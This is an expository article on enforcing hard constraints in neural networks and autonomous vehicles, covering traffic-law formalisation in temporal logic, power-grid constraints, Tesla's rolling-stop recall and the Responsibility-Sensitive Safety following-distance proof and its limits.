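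Training RCGRU with the penalty raised it from 30.78 to 31.78 f-mAP. Adding the correction eliminated its violations and was responsible for all the compliance, but raised f-mAP only slightly further, to 31.81. The one-point gain is modest, and the paper reports the best setting for each method. A different version of the penalty lowered RCGRU to 29.57.

Later results suggest that the rules help training most when labelled examples are scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, found a way to compute the penalty for all 243 rules on a graphics card that could otherwise handle about 40. With a fifth of the training labels, the best version of the penalty raised f-mAP from 26.81 to 30.76. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz version helped, raising f-mAP from 33.39 to 34.42.

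A detector that satisfies every rule and scores 31.81 out of 100 is still wrong much of the time, because only one of the millions of consistent label sets is correct for a given box. Correcting the labels to satisfy the rules can even hide an error. If a light is red and the detector gives "red" 0.55 and "green" 0.6, the smallest correction may be to delete "red". The planner then receives a consistent report of a green light, without the contradiction that would have signalled a problem. A safer design would flag the correction to the planner so that the car could slow down.

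The same holds for logical rules outside driving. A patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. Giunchiglia and colleagues used British health records to train a separate model for each period from one to ten years. The neural networks' predictions violated this rule at least once for over 99% of patients. Software could enforce the rule by raising any estimate that is lower than the previous year's, but if the five-year estimate was too high, this would make the ten-year estimate too high as well.

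### Power balance in an electricity grid

The physical law that governs a power grid has no exceptions, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit on steering. At every moment, generators must supply what users draw plus what the lines lose. Grid operators look for the cheapest way to do this without overloading equipment, a problem called optimal power flow. At each node i of the grid, the plan must satisfy

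P_gen,i − P_demand,i = V_i Σ_j V_j (G_ij cos θ_ij + B_ij sin θ_ij).

The left side is the power left at the node after local use. The right side is the power that leaves along the lines, which depends on the voltages V, the differences θ in the timing of the alternating voltages, and constants G and B that describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which moves back and forth without delivering energy but affects the voltage. Because the equations multiply voltages together and contain sines and cosines, solving them for a large grid takes a long time, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution.

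The simplified "DC" version of the equations saves time by fixing all voltages at their nominal values and ignoring losses, which makes every constraint linear. Constante Flores and colleagues built a neural network that violated no constraints on DC grids of up to 200 nodes and took less than 3 milliseconds. Their method assumes that every input has at least one acceptable output. DC3, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts its output, exceeded limits on all five grids. The neural network's speed advantage over a conventional solver was small, at 2.5 milliseconds against 5.5 on the largest grid, and the solver was faster on the smallest grids.

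The greater difficulty is that the simplified rule is false. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, point out that a DC solution never satisfies the full "AC" equations. If users draw 1,000 megawatts and the lines lose 20, a DC plan schedules only 1,000 and falls 20 short. A neural network that always satisfies its written constraint can therefore still violate the physical one every time.

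Chen and colleagues start from the DC solution and train a network to predict the correction. An optimiser then moves the result to a nearby point that satisfies the AC equations and all equipment limits. In 100 tests on a model grid with 9,241 nodes, the final plans had no violations and cost only 0.07% more than a conventional solver's, but the whole process was just 1.6 times faster. Avoiding violations also depends on the optimiser finding a solution. It did so in the tests, but the paper does not prove that it will for every demand.

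A faster version replaces the optimiser with a simpler program that calculates the rest of the grid's state from the network's generator settings. It was 40 times faster than the conventional solver and kept the power balance exact, but some generators exceeded their reactive-power limits. The largest violations were 6.7 times smaller than those of a network trained with penalties. Chen and colleagues recommend the fast version where operators can tolerate some violation of the reactive-power limits. This choice in effect treats power balance as a hard constraint and those limits as soft ones.

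In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off on grids of 57 to 793 nodes. Neural networks that left the power balance to a separate program were 40 to 140 times faster than a conventional solver. Those that predicted every voltage directly were 6,780 to about 60,000 times faster, but their plans did not balance exactly. The researchers accept a total mismatch of up to 1% across the whole grid. They also measure the mismatch at each node, because a surplus at one node can cancel a shortage at another in the total.

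Averages over test cases can hide failures in the same way. *LUMINA* (2026), a benchmark for these networks, scores them on the average size of their violations. This is useful for ranking them, but a network with a low average can still fail badly on one pattern of demand. Giraud and colleagues instead calculated an upper bound on the worst violation over a continuous range of demands, including those that no test had sampled. By penalising a rougher version of this bound during training, they cut the worst violations of generator power limits by at least 55% in the networks that left balance to a separate program. For generator voltage, the bound fell to zero on the 118-node grid, which proves that those networks obey the voltage limit throughout the range. On the other grids, the bound was as high as a tenth of the nominal voltage, so a large violation remained possible.

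## Which traffic laws can be written as strict rules?

Legislators write traffic laws for human readers, who fill the gaps with common sense. Before a car can treat a law as a hard constraint, an engineer has to turn it into a test that a program can run. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, notes that engineers express a car's behaviour as position, velocity and acceleration, while traffic rules use vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance". Some laws are easy to translate, some require someone to choose a number first, and some depend on guesses about what other people will do next.

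### From a sentence to a formula

Many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events, so researchers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language that adds operators for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of the ROAD-R rules. "Always" means at every moment from now on, "eventually" means at some moment from now on, and "until" means that one thing holds up to the moment when another begins. Temporal logic can also express time limits. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left".

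The simplest version of the red-light rule is

always (the light is red ⇒ the car does not cross the stop line),

where the arrow means "if this, then that". A program evaluates the rule at every time step, and while the light is green the rule demands nothing. "Cross" needs a definition too. A car crosses the line if the line is in front of it at one time step and no longer in front of it at the next.

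*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) uses a longer formula for German junctions. The car must obey the light for the direction in which it is turning. A green-arrow sign allows a right turn on red after a stop, so a separate rule covers that case. The car must stop at a yellow light only if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes 24 metres, so a car 40 metres away must stop and a car 15 metres away may continue.

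Such an exception is easy to get subtly wrong. Read literally, the published formula forbids crossing on yellow only if stopping has been possible at every moment since the light changed. A driver who ignores the yellow from 40 metres away is soon too close to stop, so the condition fails and the prohibition appears to lapse. A safer formula would record whether stopping was possible when the light turned yellow.

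The safe-distance rule needs a clock. Section 4(1) of the StVO, the German road traffic regulations, requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), translated this for motorways as

always (another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it did not begin to cut in within the last 3 seconds ⇒ the gap exceeds the safe distance).

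The rule allows three seconds to restore a safe distance because another driver can cut in and shorten the gap. If a car cuts in 8 metres ahead, braking cannot restore a safe distance at once, so without the allowance the ego vehicle would have no way to comply. Linear temporal logic, the simplest kind of temporal logic, cannot express a duration (*TR2MTL*, 2024). Maierhofer and colleagues therefore used metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators.

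The safe distance depends on both speeds, the reaction time and how hard each vehicle can brake. The motorway study assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the one ahead. Two cars at 120 km/h then need a gap of about 13 metres. A reaction time of one second would raise that to 36 metres without changing the logical formula.

### By how much does a car keep a rule?

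Signal temporal logic can give a number, called robustness, that is positive when the car keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. Unlike a true-or-false answer, robustness distinguishes a car that exceeds the required distance by ten metres from one that exceeds it by ten centimetres. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, consider it useful for laws about a "sufficient" distance because it shows the margin.

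For "always stay below 50 km/h", the robustness is the smallest value of 50 − v during the trip, where v is the speed in km/h. Speeds of 44, 47 and 52 km/h give margins of 6, 3 and −2, so the robustness is −2 km/h. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest value, since one success is enough. If "and" joins two rules, the robustness is the lower of their two values. This makes sense only if the engineer has put both values on a common scale, because 2 km/h and 2 metres are not comparable.

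A hard constraint requires only that robustness never falls below zero, but a larger margin protects against measurement error. If the radar can be wrong by up to 2 metres, a car with a measured margin of 5 metres is certainly keeping its distance, but one with a measured margin of 1 metre may be too close.

### Clear limits, vague words and other people's plans

Speed limits, red lights, and bans on reversing or making a U-turn on a motorway have clear thresholds. Writing them as strict rules requires only small technical choices. For example, the motorway rules count a vehicle as stationary below 0.01 m/s, because speed measurements are never exact.

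Rules with vague terms leave larger choices to whoever formalises them. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll had to choose a number for each vague term in the German dual-carriageway rules they formalised (*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, 2020). Maierhofer and colleagues had to do the same for motorways and junctions.

| Requirement or term in the law | Test in the formula | Source of the number |
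|---|---|---|
| Overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed | At least 10 km/h faster | A court ruling on trucks, which Esterle and colleagues extended to cars |
| "Dense" traffic, in which passing on the right is legal | At least 8 vehicles within 20 metres | Esterle and colleagues |
| Do not impede the flow of traffic | Less than 54 km/h below the speed the road allows | Maierhofer and colleagues |
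| Stop at a stop sign | Stand still for 3 seconds, within 1 metre of the line | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Do not endanger a car that has priority | Among other things, do not enter its path within 1 second before it arrives or 0.5 seconds after it leaves | Maierhofer and colleagues |

A traffic law can be written as a formula without choosing any numbers. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, discuss Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code, under which drivers must wait for a "safe gap" before joining a road. An earlier translation into linear temporal logic treats "there is a safe gap" as a single statement that is either true or false. The order of events is then precise, but a car cannot apply the rule until somebody defines the gap, and most of the difficult legal decisions are in such definitions. Esterle and colleagues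 call the logical structure "codification" and the definition of its terms "concretization".

Rules that depend on other people's intentions are even harder to write as strict rules. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic laws, a driver who must give way may not continue if this "might compel" others to change speed or direction abruptly. That depends on what the others intend to do. Another example is a motorway rule that forbids moving into the right-hand lane when a car ahead on the slip road is about to join. Maierhofer and colleagues express "about to join" as "is eventually on the main carriageway". This works on a recording, where the program can check what happened next. A car on the road has to predict whether the other car will join, so a strictly enforced rule is only as reliable as that prediction.

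### Who decides what "sufficient" means?

Maierhofer and colleagues describe four steps for turning law into logic: collecting the relevant statutes and court decisions, restating each rule precisely in ordinary language, defining the terms, and combining them into a formula. The ordinary-language version lets lawyers, who may not read temporal logic, check the meaning.

Courts have already settled what some terms in traffic law mean. German law does not define overtaking, but in 1968 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that passing a vehicle is enough, even without a change of lane. So a car that stays in the right-hand lane and drives past a slower one on its left has overtaken on the right, which is normally illegal.

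Other questions have no answer yet. Esterle and colleagues found no official figure that defines dense traffic. They also found that German law gives motorway traffic priority over joining traffic, but requires cars to merge alternately where a lane ends. The law doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first, and they ask legislators to clarify this.

Maierhofer and colleagues attribute the vagueness to courts' need to judge cases with little evidence. Vague terms also let one rule cover both a dry motorway and an icy lane, which require different distances. But a court can decide after a crash what distance was sufficient, while a car needs the number beforehand. In practice, the manufacturer chooses it, and a court may later disagree. Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by amending traffic law, and regulators can do so through vehicle approval rules. Researchers and manufacturers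 can propose numbers but cannot make them law.

### How often do people break the formalised rules?

Once a rule is written as a formula, a program can check it against recordings of human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles in drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds. Only 62.92% of the vehicles always kept a safe distance, 77.92% obeyed the speed rule, and 36.56% obeyed all eight rules.

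The individual violation rates add up to about 65%, and about 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so hardly any vehicle broke more than one. Most drivers who followed too closely did not also speed. Some of the speeding may have been minor, since the speed rule limits trucks to 80 km/h. The perfect scores for other rules mean little, because situations such as a U-turn on the motorway never occurred in the recordings.

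Esterle and colleagues studied recordings of busy merging traffic in Germany and China. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead for about 8% of the time in the German data and 4% in the Chinese data. The motorway study's figure of 37% is much higher, partly because it is a share of vehicles, not of time, and includes any vehicle that was too close even briefly. In both datasets, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. About 1% of vehicles in the German data and more than 2% in the Chinese data broke the rule on merging alternately.

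These numbers depend on the definitions. Esterle and colleagues found more unsafe following than an earlier study because they included a reaction time of one second. They also used the recordings to find mistakes in their definitions, since a formula is probably wrong if nearly every driver violates it.

At two German junctions, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, but most never passed a stop sign and so could not break it. Of those that passed one, more than a fifth must have broken the rule. Many rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it. The formula for the rule also requires a three-second wait, which is stricter than many drivers' idea of stopping.

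A network that imitates drivers who break the law by following too closely will learn to do the same. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that a strictly lawful car need not obstruct traffic, because a computer reacts faster than a person and can safely follow at a shorter distance.

### Why conforming to traffic law takes more than its rules

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Prakken found that Dutch traffic law is more precise than most other law because drivers have to coordinate quickly and cannot reason from first principles at a crossing. It also states which instruction takes priority in many conflicts. For example, temporary signs override permanent ones, and police officers' instructions override both.

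The main obstacle is Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions, and in effect it adds an exception to every specific rule for cases where obeying the rule would endanger or impede traffic. Engineers cannot list all these cases in advance, so most of the specific rules fail the requirement that a hard constraint have no exceptions. Engineers can still enforce these rules strictly within a narrow operational design domain if the exceptions there are few and known.

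Extra caution can itself conflict with traffic law. Prakken recounts how police in California stopped a Google self-driving car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety, but the police held that the car had broken a state law against driving slowly enough to impede traffic.

Prakken concludes that a car's behaviour should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", with the law as one consideration among several. His examples are crossing a forbidden line to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming, and slightly exceeding the speed limit in a queue of cars that are all speeding. The case for the first is strong because a car that never crossed the line could be stuck behind a broken-down lorry for hours. Speeding is harder to defend because the car can usually slow down. A developer who accepts both still has to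 decide exactly when the software may break the law.

### Tesla's rolling stop

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a software release in October 2020 added a "rolling stop" function to the test version of its Full Self-Driving system. The function let cars pass through junctions with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping.

The car did this only if seven conditions held. The function had to be switched on in the settings, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

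So the software was designed to commit the violation, following a precise rule that differed from the law. Green Car Reports notes that rolling through stop signs is illegal in most US states. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that "there were no safety issues". But Tesla declared the function a safety-related defect in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*.

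Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function in the 15 months before the recall, and it could point out that human drivers also make rolling stops, as the German recordings show. However, the conditions for rolling through depended on what the software detected. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the car would roll through as if no cyclist were there. The legal rule offers some protection against this failure, because a car that always stops does so whether or not it detects the cyclist, and it gains time to look again before moving off.

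A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same driving system. The problems included failing to stop completely at junctions and not always following speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

### Can language models translate the law?

Formalising law by hand is slow. The German studies published nine motorway rules, five junction rules and six dual-carriageway rules. Researchers have therefore tried to automate it with large language models. *TR2MTL* was an early attempt to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) produces rules in Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning.

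*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) reports accuracy on a related task, translating ordinary instructions into linear temporal logic. The user sets a target success rate, and the program asks for help when it cannot choose one formula. With targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, it translated 94.44%, 96.77% and 99.24% of the test instructions correctly, and it asked for help in fewer than 0.4% of cases.

The test instructions came from the same collection as the examples used to calibrate the program. Statutes have more exceptions and cross-references, so these rates may not apply to them. Even at an error rate of 0.8%, translating a traffic code with 200 rules would produce one or two wrong formulas, and a car that strictly enforced a wrong formula would make the same mistake every time the rule applied.

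Measuring the errors is also difficult. *LTLGuard* (2026) counts a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to an expected formula. This test requires someone to have already written the correct formula, which nobody has done for a newly translated law. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with sentences that have more than one valid reading. For example, "one lane must always stay free" could mean that the same lane stays free throughout, which is what an ambulance needs, or that at every moment some lane is free, perhaps a different one each time. The evaluation requires a translator to produce every valid reading, and it uses another language model to judge answers that do not match exactly, so the reported accuracy partly depends on that model's judgments.

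The legal text gives no number for "sufficient distance", so a language model that produces one has taken it from somewhere else or made it up. Someone with legal knowledge still has to check the result, and the plain-language restatement that Maierhofer and colleagues recommend would make the check easier.

Some systems use language models during driving instead. Manas and colleagues describe one by Cai and colleagues that retrieves the local law and uses a language model to work out how it applies, for example when the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights. This is flexible, but a model's advice is not a hard constraint. *SanDRA* (2025) combines a language model that makes driving decisions with formalised traffic rules, including the German safe-distance rule.

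### Different countries, different formulas

A formula that is correct in one country may be wrong in another. Often only a number changes, such as a speed limit. Sometimes an exception changes. Germany allows a right turn on red only where a green-arrow sign permits it, whereas much of the United States allows it unless a sign forbids it. In other cases the whole rule is different. At a German junction without signs, traffic from the right has priority. At an American all-way stop, the first car to arrive usually goes first, so the American formula needs a record of the order of arrival.

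The Vienna Convention gives many countries a common starting point, but Maierhofer and colleagues consider it difficult to formalise because it is less concrete than national law. Researchers have instead worked on one jurisdiction at a time. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how Bhuiyan formalised the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, and asked experts to interpret the simulated results.

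Differences between countries also make violation rates hard to compare. Esterle and colleagues applied formulas derived from German law to drivers in China, who broke the overtaking-speed rule much more often than drivers in Germany. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was different regulations, a different local idea of a "substantial" speed advantage, or different traffic.

Terms such as "in the same lane" and "in front of" mean the same everywhere, so Maierhofer and colleagues define them separately from the national rules that use them. A developer entering a new country can reuse those definitions, but still needs local lawyers to check the exceptions and numbers in that country's rules.

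## How is "keep a safe distance" turned into a guarantee?

German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop if it brakes suddenly, but does not specify the distance in metres. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of formal driving rules that Mobileye published in 2017, gives a formula for the distance and a proof that a car that keeps it will not run into the vehicle ahead. The proof is short enough to follow in full, and each of its assumptions can fail on a real road.

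### Why no car can promise never to crash

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars close ahead, close behind and on both sides. If the driver on the left steers into it, the ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it, so a boxed-in car has no absolutely safe action. Cars get boxed in on every motorway with more than two lanes, and a car could rule this out only by "staying in the parking lot".

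They therefore settle for a weaker goal. The car should never cause a crash, and it should be careful enough to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS expresses it in five rules:

1. Keep from running into the vehicle ahead.
2. When changing lanes, never cut in recklessly.
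3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

Words such as "recklessly" and "careful" are as vague as the language of traffic law, so RSS replaces them with formulas that include limits on what a driver may expect of other people. The first rule has the simplest formula.

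### The following-distance formula

Two cars drive in the same direction in a single lane. The leader brakes as hard as it can, and the follower has to stop without touching it. A car braking at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, and the rest of the formula adds up distances of this kind. In this example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

The follower can take up to ρ seconds to begin braking, where ρ is 0.5 here. At its initial speed v_r, it travels v_r ρ, or 10 metres, during the longest delay.

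The rear car may also have been speeding up when the leader braked. If it accelerates at its maximum rate a, here 2 m/s², it travels another ½aρ², or 0.25 metres, and reaches v_r + aρ, or 21 m/s.

Then the follower brakes. The formula uses b, the weakest braking the follower is sure to deliver, which is 4 m/s² here. Stopping from 21 m/s at that rate takes (v_r + aρ)²/(2b), or 55.1 metres.

Meanwhile the leader has moved on. If it brakes at no more than B, here 8 m/s², it travels at least v_f²/(2B) from its initial speed v_f, which is 25 metres, and the follower can use that space. The smallest safe gap is therefore

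d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here it is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, about two seconds of driving.

The gap depends most on the follower's brakes. If b falls from 4 to 2 m/s², the braking term doubles and the gap grows to 95.5 metres. Doubling the response time to one second gives a gap of 56.5 metres. If the leader could stop instantly, the gap would be 65.4 metres.

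The choice of b depends partly on comfort. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. A developer who assumed emergency braking at 8 m/s² instead would need a gap of only 12.8 metres in the same example, but passengers would have a much rougher ride whenever the car in front braked hard.

### The proper response and the proof

A safe gap protects the following car only if the car reacts when the gap becomes too short. RSS requires a reaction known as the proper response. During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is too short.

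One proof that this works compares where the two cars would stop. Let x_r be the position of the follower's front and x_f the position of the leader's back. The follower, braking at b, would stop at x_r + v_r²/(2b). The leader, braking at B, would stop at x_f + v_f²/(2B). Braking at exactly b keeps the follower's stopping point fixed, and braking harder moves it back. The leader's stopping point cannot move back while the leader brakes no harder than B. So if the follower's stopping point is behind the leader's when the follower begins to brake, it stays behind. The distance formula ensures that it is behind at that moment, even if the follower accelerated for the whole response time.

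The cars must also not touch on the way to their stopping points. If they did, the follower would be moving at least as fast as the leader at the moment of contact. With b smaller than B, it would also need more room to stop, so its stopping point would lie beyond the leader's, which is impossible. Hasuo reaches the same conclusion by checking the four ways the two speeds can develop, and he calls the condition b < B crucial.

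Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to extend the result from one braking manoeuvre to a whole trip. The car sets off, at the start or after a stop, only when the gap is safe. If the gap becomes too short, the car begins the proper response at that moment, which prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each stretch of the trip therefore begins from a safe gap and contains no collision, however long the trip is.

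This turns a question about the future into a check on present positions and speeds, which a program can perform many times a second. The proof also works for any planner. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) says such proofs are simple because RSS rules do not mention the internal workings of the automated vehicle. A neural network can choose the speed as long as something makes the car brake in time, so engineers use RSS to trigger backup controllers.

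RSS handles traffic with more than two cars by treating the ego vehicle and each neighbour as a separate pair. Each pair gives a limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the car follows the strictest one. This works because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a leading car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between a braking leader and a fast follower would have to accelerate and brake at once.

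### What the theorem assumes about other people

The following-distance theorem assumes that the lead car never brakes harder than B or rolls backwards. It also assumes correct measurements of distance and speed, which Mobileye hopes to ensure with redundant sensors.

The other rules require more cooperation from other drivers. RSS also sets a safe sideways distance, but it treats a situation as dangerous only if the sideways and lengthwise distances are both too short, so that two cars can drive side by side. If a neighbour drifts towards the ego vehicle, the neighbour must stop drifting. If it does not, the fifth rule requires the ego vehicle to take evasive action, but only if it can do so without violating its duties to others. Such a manoeuvre is not guaranteed to exist, and the boxed-in car has none.

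When two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, both must brake. With the numbers used above, two cars that each travel at 20 m/s and brake at 4 m/s² need 130.8 metres between them. If only one brakes, that distance does not prevent a crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian standing on a residential street. They assume the person can accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, covering half a metre in total. The car must be able to stop without coming within half a metre of where the person stood. This assumption is reasonable for an adult who steps out and then notices the car, but a child chasing a ball will not stop after half a metre.

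Hidden objects require a similar compromise. The leader may block the follower's view of a stationary car, then swerve around it at the last moment. To be safe against this at 30 m/s, a follower that brakes at 10 m/s² would need about 45 metres for braking alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this too much for normal motorway driving, since many people drive closer. They let the follower assume that the leader is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If that assumption is wrong and there is no room to swerve, the follower may hit the stationary car, and the researchers concede that no one may be clearly responsible for such a crash.

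If everyone follows the rules, no collisions occur. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia". Hasuo thinks this is unrealistic on real roads because human drivers will not always comply. He sees the rules as a contract that lets each driver rely on the others and makes a driver who breaks it liable for the resulting crash. This matters to manufacturers because they would know in advance which crashes they must pay for.

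RSS can assign responsibility badly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that a vehicle may depart from the proper response in a way that helps other road users and still be held responsible under RSS if a collision follows.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object to the pairwise checks. If the ego vehicle brakes repeatedly for no good reason, the car behind it may brake too, and a third car may run into the second. The ego vehicle has hit nobody and kept its distance from the car ahead, so it has complied with RSS. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated some of the rules into a formal logic of obligation and showed that, on their reading, RSS permits a car to facilitate crashes between others. The third car should have kept a safe distance, but 37% of the vehicles in the German motorway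 recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues studied failed to do so at some point, and a good driver takes this into account.

### When the follower has the better brakes

Mobileye's formula also has a gap even when other people make no mistakes. The proof requires b to be smaller than B, but the published lemma does not state this condition. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens when the condition does not hold. Intel, Mobileye's owner, funded the study and employed Weast.

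For example, a car with good brakes might be following a loaded lorry. The car is doing 25 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the lorry is doing 20 m/s and brakes at no more than 4 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a safe gap of 5 metres. That gap puts the car's calculated stopping point behind the lorry's, but the car hits the lorry while both are still moving, about 0.7 seconds after the lorry begins to brake, at a relative speed of 7 m/s.

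The original formula compares only the final positions, but here the cars are closest while both are still moving, at the moment when their speeds are equal. During the response time, the gap shrinks by

(v_r − v_f)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ²,

which is 3.25 metres. The car is then faster than the lorry by Δ = v_r − v_f + (a + B)ρ, or 8 m/s, and the gap shrinks by a further Δ²/(2(b − B)), or 8 metres, before the speeds match. The car therefore needs 11.25 metres. Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by taking the larger of this distance and the original one whenever the follower has better brakes and is still faster at the end of the response time.

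A developer could avoid the correction by always assuming that the leader brakes at least as hard as the ego vehicle. That assumption would require 30 metres in this example, so the correction is useful for a car that can recognise a lorry and account for its weaker brakes.

### Nobody knows the exact braking rates

A more difficult problem is that b and B vary even for the same car, because they depend on its tyres, its brakes and the small patch of road under each wheel.

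Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1g, or 9.8 m/s², but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads, because owners fit better brakes and stickier tyres. The ego vehicle can also brake less sharply than its makers expect if its brakes are overheated or wet from a puddle, or if its tyres are cold or worn. In snow, the lead vehicle may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

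Slopes change the result too. On a downhill slope of angle θ, the greatest possible braking is roughly

g(μ cos θ − sin θ),

where μ is the friction coefficient. On a 10% slope, this lowers the limit from 7.8 to 6.8 m/s² on a dry road and from 4.9 to 3.9 m/s² on a wet one. On ice, nothing is left and the car slides. Bends reduce the available braking further.

The safest response is to use the worst value of everything. Koopman and colleagues calculated the distances this requires when both cars are doing 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a greatest acceleration of 0.3g. Some of their results, in metres, are:

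| Leader's hardest braking | Follower sure of 0.05–0.1g | 0.3–0.4g | 0.6–1.0g | 1g or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5–0.6g | 674.1 | 78.8 | 19.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.7–1.0g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| 1g or more | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

Each cell uses the worst values in its range. The bottom row has no upper limit on the leader's braking, so the leader can in effect stop instantly. A car that had to be safe in every cell would have to stay 727 metres behind the car ahead, whether the road was dry or icy.

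This reduces permissiveness, which is how much useful behaviour a safety rule still allows. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) argues that a car that assumed every vehicle ahead had race-car brakes would hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. Weast wants reasonable assumptions that reflect local driving habits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values for these assumptions, and supporters of RSS have brought the idea into work on standards such as IEEE 2846.

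A lower B makes the car more useful, but the theorem then covers fewer situations. If regulators set B at 8 m/s² and a sports car brakes at 10, the follower may hit it despite complying fully with the rule. In the example at 20 m/s, setting B at 10 would have required a gap of 45.4 metres instead of 40.4. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the car in front brakes no harder than B was false in this case.

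Even a following distance of 727 metres would not be safe in every case. The leader could hit a boulder and stop more abruptly than any brakes would allow, or it could slide backwards down an icy hill. Koopman and colleagues describe a valley with ice at the bottom, where the leader slides through, climbs the far side and slides back into the ego vehicle, which cannot stop either. They also point out that there is always some chance of a run of bad sensor readings, so no proof about a real car can be perfect.

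### Smaller domains, each with its own proof

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small "micro-operational design domains". One might cover flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another steep roads with patches of ice. Engineers set strict limits for each domain on factors such as friction, slope and braking, then calculate the worst-case distance within those limits only. Each cell in the table is one of these small domains.

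While driving, the car estimates which domain it is in and uses that domain's distance. If the road turns icy, it switches to a domain with longer distances. It can also switch before it detects any ice, for example when the temperature is near freezing and the map shows a bridge ahead, because bridges freeze before the rest of the road. If conditions fall outside every normal domain, the car enters a defensive one, which usually means it stops.

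Dividing a domain is worthwhile only if it shortens the safe distance in a common situation and the car can tell which part applies. A car that cannot detect brake wear cannot use a separate domain for worn brakes, so it might have to test its brakes from time to time. Each domain also gives engineers a specific worst case to reproduce on a test track.

Koopman and colleagues put uncertainty into the choice of domain rather than the distance formula, because adding probability distributions to the formula would lose the benefit of a proof. The car starts with a prior probability for each hazard and updates it with evidence. A child running into the road is unlikely in the middle of the night, more likely when children are nearby, and very likely just after a ball has rolled out, in which case the car would slow to a crawl. They leave the mathematics of transitions between domains to future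 work.

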